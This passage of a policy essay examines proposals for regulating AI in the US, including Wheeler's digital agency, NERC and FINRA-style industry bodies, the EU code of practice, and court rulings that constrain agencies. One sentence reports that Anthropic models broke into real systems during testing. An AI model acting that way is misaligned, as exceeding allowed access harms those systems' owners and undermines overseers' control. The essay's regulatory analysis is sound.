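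Agreement has also become harder to reach. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), the board twice used a special power in 2024 that it hadn't used for more than a decade, because the industry couldn't agree on standards that FERC had ordered. One standard dealt with keeping solar plants and similar generators running through grid disturbances, and the other dealt with cold weather. Membership of the group that votes on standards fell 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and some companies said they could no longer keep up with the work.

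Mitchell's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* reports that NERC's board accepted a larger overhaul in February 2026. The overhaul includes simpler voting and a faster route for urgent projects, according to MRO's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. NAESB, which writes business standards for the energy industry, describes 2026 and 2027 as transition years. NERC will thus have spent more than two years just changing its procedure.

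Christopher Covino recommended the NERC model for AI in an article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, but acknowledged that the grid's version took decades to develop. An AI agency would have to build a similar system while the models it oversees change within months. The precedents show that Wheeler's arrangement can produce binding rules, but not that it can produce them quickly, and speed was his main reason for proposing it.

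### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has since tried something close to Wheeler's procedure. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and called for a code of practice, due by May 2, 2025, to spell them out. The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Drafting began on September 30, 2024, and the Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

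The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the act, but not merely for breaking the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and other companies have to show it some other way. The Commission's power to impose these fines began in August 2026, 22 months after drafting of the code started.

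A large mixed group can produce a detailed AI code in under a year, as the Europeans did, and NERC usually takes longer. But a European legislature had already settled the basic duties, and independent experts controlled the text, so they didn't need the companies' agreement. Wheeler's agency would have neither advantage. Signing the European code was also voluntary, so Meta could avoid it by not signing. Wheeler's codes would bind every company they covered, and a company in Meta's position would probably sue.

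### Does the first government to regulate set the terms?

Wheeler thinks the United States has little time to write its rules. In the 2023 Brookings essay he wrote that the first government to make rules "defines the discussion from that point forward for all nations." His example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which other countries copied and many companies applied worldwide. He also noted that Google wasn't offering its chatbot Bard in the EU, reportedly because of privacy rules. Google launched Bard there a month later, after making changes to satisfy the Irish privacy regulator. This fits his claim that early rules have influence.

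China fits less well with the idea that the first government to regulate sets the model for others. Its binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, but Western governments did not adopt them as their model. Being first seems to matter less than having a large market that foreign companies want to enter and rules that other governments find acceptable.

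The AI Act has had some influence on other countries' laws, such as South Korea's, which took effect in January 2026 and also sets stricter duties for riskier uses. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. One reason was that companies needed technical standards in order to comply, and the expert committees writing them were late. Wheeler also wants to delegate his codes to expert committees.

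A country that regulates second can learn from such problems. Wheeler acknowledges that a "fast follower" can succeed if it doesn't wait too long, but he gives no reason to think the United States has missed its chance.

### What the courts would allow

Wheeler saw part of the legal problem early. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), he and a co-author, also formerly of the FCC, wrote that nobody knew whether a new digital agency's important decisions would survive the major questions doctrine, because the Court has never said exactly which decisions count as major. *Emerging Technology Governance in the Shadow of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Monast, 2023) calls the doctrine "poorly defined and potentially boundless."

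Wheeler and his co-author considered three ways around it:

- The Court might apply the doctrine only to Democratic policies, a hope they expressed with open irony. In February 2026 the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.
- Congress could spell out every important power. They doubted that such a bill could pass, because they had worked on the 1996 Telecommunications Act and remembered that vague language had been necessary to win votes.
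- Governments could buy AI only from companies that kept the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House. This would be hard to challenge in court, but a company that sells companion chatbots to lonely people doesn't need government customers.

Precise drafting matters more since 2024, when courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If the statute bans "manipulation" without defining it, a judge decides whether a well-timed suspenseful story counts. Congress can still expressly authorize the agency to define the term, and courts then check whether the agency stayed within that authority.

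The Constitution also limits how much rulemaking Congress can hand to private groups. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set terms for the rest. Courts have since accepted private bodies that work under a government agency's control, and in 2025 the Court upheld the FCC's use of a private company to run its telephone and broadband subsidy fund. The limit may depend on whether the agency can change the private body's rules. In 2022 an appeals court struck down a horse-racing law under which a private authority wrote safety rules that the FTC could only approve or reject. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules, and a different appeals court upheld the amended law. NERC has operated for two decades under a supervisor that can't rewrite its standards, but a new AI body would be legally safer if the agency could edit its rules line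 by line, as Wheeler proposes.

Editing by the agency creates a different risk, because the president now has more power over the people who do it. In March 2025, President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any misconduct, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. They reasoned that an agency exercises executive power if it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to fire its leaders at will.

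The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies, including FERC, are now on "precarious legal footing." *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics fear the president could use the decision against FERC. On the same day, the Court allowed Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to stay in office during her lawsuit, citing the country's tradition of independent central banking, but an AI agency would have no such tradition to rely on.

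Wheeler's agency would write and enforce binding rules, so the president could almost certainly fire its commissioners at will. In the chatbot example, a president close to one of the companies could press the agency to delete the ban when it edits the code, or never to name the issue. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners for any decision, so that at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. It adds that this could slow an agency down or stop it from acting, but Wheeler wants the agency because it could act quickly.

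In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch went further and argued that Congress should take back the lawmaking powers it has given to agencies (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). If a majority ever agreed, Wheeler's agency might be able to draft codes but would need Congress to pass each one.

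## Who should regulate: a new agency, existing regulators or an industry body

Congress never voted on the agency Wheeler wants, and the courts and the president could both limit it. The alternatives look easier because existing regulators already have statutes and an industry body could begin work without one.

Few defenders of these alternatives were replying to Wheeler, though Rozenshtein questioned him directly in 2024. Two of the clearest arguments against an AI agency date from the weeks around the May 2023 Senate hearing, before Wheeler published his essay, and the most detailed analyses of an industry body from 2026 don't mention him.

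### The case for existing regulators

On the day of the hearing, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, called a national AI regulator with licensing powers a "seriously flawed" idea. Omaar argued that one agency for all AI makes no more sense than one agency for all human decisions. Harm in consumer lending has little in common with harm in a hospital, so different agencies regulate them. Omaar added that the United States never created a federal internet agency. That example probably won't persuade Wheeler, because his case for an agency rests largely on what internet platforms got away with.

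The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, written soon after the hearing, distinguishes technical knowledge of AI from judgment about when to restrict its use. Technical knowledge is much the same in every industry, and the paper accepts that there may be some advantage in collecting it in one place. But judging when to restrict a use of AI is different in policing than in music, and dozens of agencies already have people who can do it for their own fields. In the paper's view, an agency with power over every use would become "a shadow legislator."

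The paper also warns of capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it regulates, and argues that regulators of a single industry run the highest risk. The two objections mostly apply to different kinds of agency. An agency that regulated every use of AI would be hard for OpenAI or Google to capture, because it would also hear from banks, hospitals and carmakers with conflicting interests. An agency for model developers alone would be easier to capture but would hardly replace Congress. Wheeler hasn't said clearly which of the two he wants, so he has to answer both objections.

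Wheeler usually argues that sector-by-sector action is not a national policy. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein pointed out that the government has no department of computers, only computer staff in every agency. Wheeler answered that the new agency should be "a resource for all the other agencies." He thought the road safety and drug regulators probably had the powers they needed for AI in cars and medical implants. He wanted the new agency to handle broader problems, such as privacy and competition, that he said Congress had been "sweeping under the rug" for 25 years.

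Wheeler's answer accepts much of Omaar's point. It also brings him closer to R Street, which likewise sees some value in a central pool of technical knowledge. But experts can advise other agencies without the power to write rules. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Congress could enlarge. Wheeler's answer is a better argument for a shared technical staff than for a new regulator.

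Existing law has worked better on AI than Wheeler's criticism of old statutes suggests, though slowly. In December 2023, under Lina Khan, the FTC used its 1914 statute to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the system it used from 2012 to 2020 had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2025, under new leadership, the FTC used its existing powers to order seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

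Khan was still making this argument in fall 2026. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) introduced an interview about her op-ed, which ran under a headline calling for officials to use the "plenty of laws on the books." In August, Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told House Democrats much the same about finance, writing that existing powers "go a long way, if regulators want to use them."

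The president can now fire the FTC's commissioners, so the agency will probably use its powers against AI companies only when the White House doesn't object. A new agency would have the same problem. Speed is also a problem. In September 2026, Baer and Wheeler's *Too little, too late* repeated Wheeler's 2020 complaint that antitrust enforcement comes too late.

Congress could also strengthen existing agencies. In August 2023 Alex Engler, then a fellow at Brookings, proposed letting them subpoena information about algorithms and write rules for the most consequential ones in their fields, such as hiring or lending. This would address Senator Coons's complaint at the hearing that existing regulators lack legal powers.

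Relying on existing regulators would still leave nobody in charge of a general-purpose model before someone puts it to a particular use. R Street notes that the agencies for cars, drugs and consumer products can order recalls. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kevin Frazier, one of Wheeler's 2024 interviewers, argues in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) that existing government systems can neither detect the risks of highly capable models nor judge whether developers' precautions are adequate. This is the strongest reason to create a new body, but it applies only to a small number of models, whereas Wheeler's agency would also cover digital platforms.

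### Two bills and a staffing problem

Wheeler's essay mentions two efforts in the Senate to create a digital agency. The Bennet-Welch bill was closer to his design. Its Digital Platform Commission would have had a council of technologists, company representatives and public-interest experts to propose codes of conduct. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham were still drafting their bill when the essay appeared, and they introduced it in July 2023. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission would have required the largest platforms to hold a federal license, which they could lose for repeated and serious misconduct.

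Wheeler objects that licenses protect incumbents, but this license would have applied only to dominant companies, so it wouldn't have kept newcomers out. It was arguably a better use of licensing than Altman's proposal.

Neither bill got a committee vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The idea of a new agency still has some support. At a conference in February 2026, Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, called the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and said, "You actually need another agency," according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026). Levin thought a body focused on the digital economy would protect consumers better than the FCC or the FTC. He and Wheeler had already written about AI regulation together in 2024.

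The best argument for creating a new agency comes from Wheeler's time at the FCC. He said in the 2024 interview that an old agency has "muscle memory," and that so do the members of Congress who oversee it and the judges who review its decisions. As chairman, he was constantly answering complaints from Congress about what he was doing to the internet. But only the staff of a new agency would be new, since it would still answer to the same congressional committees and courts.

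An AI regulator would also have trouble finding staff. Rozenshtein noted that Silicon Valley pays some machine learning engineers millions of dollars, and asked how an agency could keep up. Wheeler said that "it has to try" and would need a special effort to attract and pay experts. He added that the government had managed to sequence the human genome. That project had a fixed goal and could end once scientists reached it, but an AI regulator would have to keep people who understand each new generation of models while the companies it regulates try to hire them.

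Congress lets the SEC and the bank regulators pay staff more than most agencies can, but not millions. The staff shortage is also a problem for the approach Omaar and R Street favor, because dozens of existing agencies would have to compete for the same few people, while one central staff would need fewer of them.

### The turn to an industry body in 2026

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, argues for a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA. He argues that a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers, so each company has a reason to cut corners even if all of them would prefer not to. He cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead. Thomas claims several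 advantages for such an organization, including that it could offer market salaries because the industry pays for it.

If every leading developer had to join the same body and follow the same rules, careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. Thomas would build on the Frontier ModelForum, an industry group that most leading developers already belong to. Congress would make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size, measured by something such as computing power or revenue, and a new federal agency would have the final say over the rules.

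Thomas also has a better answer to the velocity challenge than Wheeler's six steps. When FINRA makes a minor rule change, it takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. An AI body could update a safety test the same way. Deciding what counts as minor would be hard, because a small change to a test can determine whether a model worth billions of dollars passes.

Antitrust law is a practical obstacle to an industry body, since competitors who meet to agree on safety could also agree on prices. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Levin asked the government to declare that it would allow companies to cooperate on safety, as it did in 2014 for sharing information about cyberattacks. Thomas wants Congress to write the protection into the statute.

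The companies adopted the idea that summer:

- **June 25:** Google published a white paper on AI governance. In the summary by Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, an industry-backed organization under federal oversight would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Existing laws, updated where necessary, would cover widely used applications.
- **July 14:** Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a framework for a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved itself, it would become a condition for releasing a model in the United States.
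- **July 17:** Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described it as an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

The idea also appealed to some opponents of regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) saw "real appeal" in the FINRA comparison, as long as the system didn't have to cover every model.

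Wheeler named FINRA as a precedent in 2023 and 2024, but there is no evidence that his work led to these proposals. FINRA is an obvious model for an industry that wants to write its own rules under supervision. The 2026 proposals are also narrower than Wheeler's. Under Google's plan, for example, companion chatbots that pressure lonely users to stay would fall under existing law.

Hassabis's timetable looks workable. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks models can complete grows by only about a fifth in 30 days, so the reviewers would still be testing something close to the newest models. The last stage of his plan is harder to reconcile with White House policy, because a review that a company must complete before it can release a model is very close to a license. Less than two weeks before the Bloomberg report, the outgoing adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing,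 according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### Money, access and measurement

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy experts, accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they think its success depends on details that nobody has settled.

Critics of an industry body worry most about its dependence on members for funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA tries to prevent this kind of conflict by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The problem could be worse in AI, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an AI body might have a dozen, so it could lose a large share of its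 income if one of them withheld its fees. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, which is true for the government but doesn't make the body less dependent on them.

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while the companies would pay for shared testing tools. Independent institutions such as RAND, a research organization with long experience of classified work, would run the tests.

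Access is another problem, because evaluators now see a model only if its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. Their proposal includes models that a company uses only internally, so it would cover cases that Hassabis's review before release would miss, such as the Anthropic models that broke into real systems during testing. But access to every leading American model would also make the body a prime target for spies.

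Measurement may be the most serious difficulty. Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate means little if the company changes the model a week later. For now, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, and call early results provisional. It's hard to see how a government could block a release based on a provisional result. Hassabis would make the review compulsory once it has proved itself, but nobody can tell when it has without agreement on how to measure danger.

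Thomas would borrow safety staff from the companies to help write audit rules, but those staff would be writing rules for an employer they expect to return to. To hire and keep evaluators, Nguyen and colleagues prefer scholarships in exchange for service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from treating the job as a step toward a company salary.

### Wheeler's answer to the companies

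Hassabis had already raised the idea of a US-led standards body on June 17, at a summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Wheeler replied on July 1, two weeks before the written framework appeared. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026), he advised governments to accept the offer with two changes: government and civil society should help write the standards, and somebody must enforce them.

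Hassabis wants to test for dangerous abilities, while Wheeler wants standards for how the companies treat competitors and customers, including access to computing power and connections for application developers. This follows from Wheeler's turn to market power earlier in the year. His "acceptance" is therefore closer to a counterproposal, and Google would have little reason to agree to it.

Wheeler's two precedents are the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks. (He says G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bankers from a larger group of countries founded it in 1974. Its third set of rules, Basel III, followed the crisis.) Neither body can punish a company directly. The task force blacklists countries, and Basel's rules bind a bank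 only after its national regulator adopts them. An AI version would therefore need a regulator in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Wheeler's article doesn't mention the digital agency he has wanted since 2020, but his precedents suggest that his plan still needs it.

The Trump administration chose a much looser approach, a voluntary agreement with AI companies. In September its AI adviser David Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On September 29, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page agreement at the White House. They promised "robust internal controls" against hacking and partnerships with outside auditors, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called the agreement "morally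 binding," but it sets no penalty for violations. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed Europe's code of practice, are not among the six signatories.

Earlier that month, Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* had made the case against such an arrangement, examining efforts to regulate frontier AI and the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. His *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) then objected in October that the agreement lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He has a point, since a one-page agreement leaves little room to specify what an auditor must examine or who sees the results. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concluded that the agreement needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

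In November, in McCarthy's interview *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler* (2026), Wheeler said that the United States could learn a great deal from Europe. He had praised Europe's risk-based approach in 2023, when its AI Act was still a draft.

### Federal law in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had created neither a digital agency nor a supervised industry body for AI. No federal law required developers to submit frontier models for outside testing before release, and the September agreement did not change that.

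Existing regulators therefore have the job by default. Congress has occasionally added to their work, as it did with the Take It Down Act of 2025. The FTC enforces that law, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without a person's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request. Having an existing agency address a specific harm is roughly what Omaar and Engler had in mind, but Congress was able to pass this law because almost none of its members would defend the harm.

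States have passed many of the other rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers "onerous." It proposes withholding federal broadband money from states that have such laws. Several states have resisted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to follow the states' rules unless Congress or a court overrides them.
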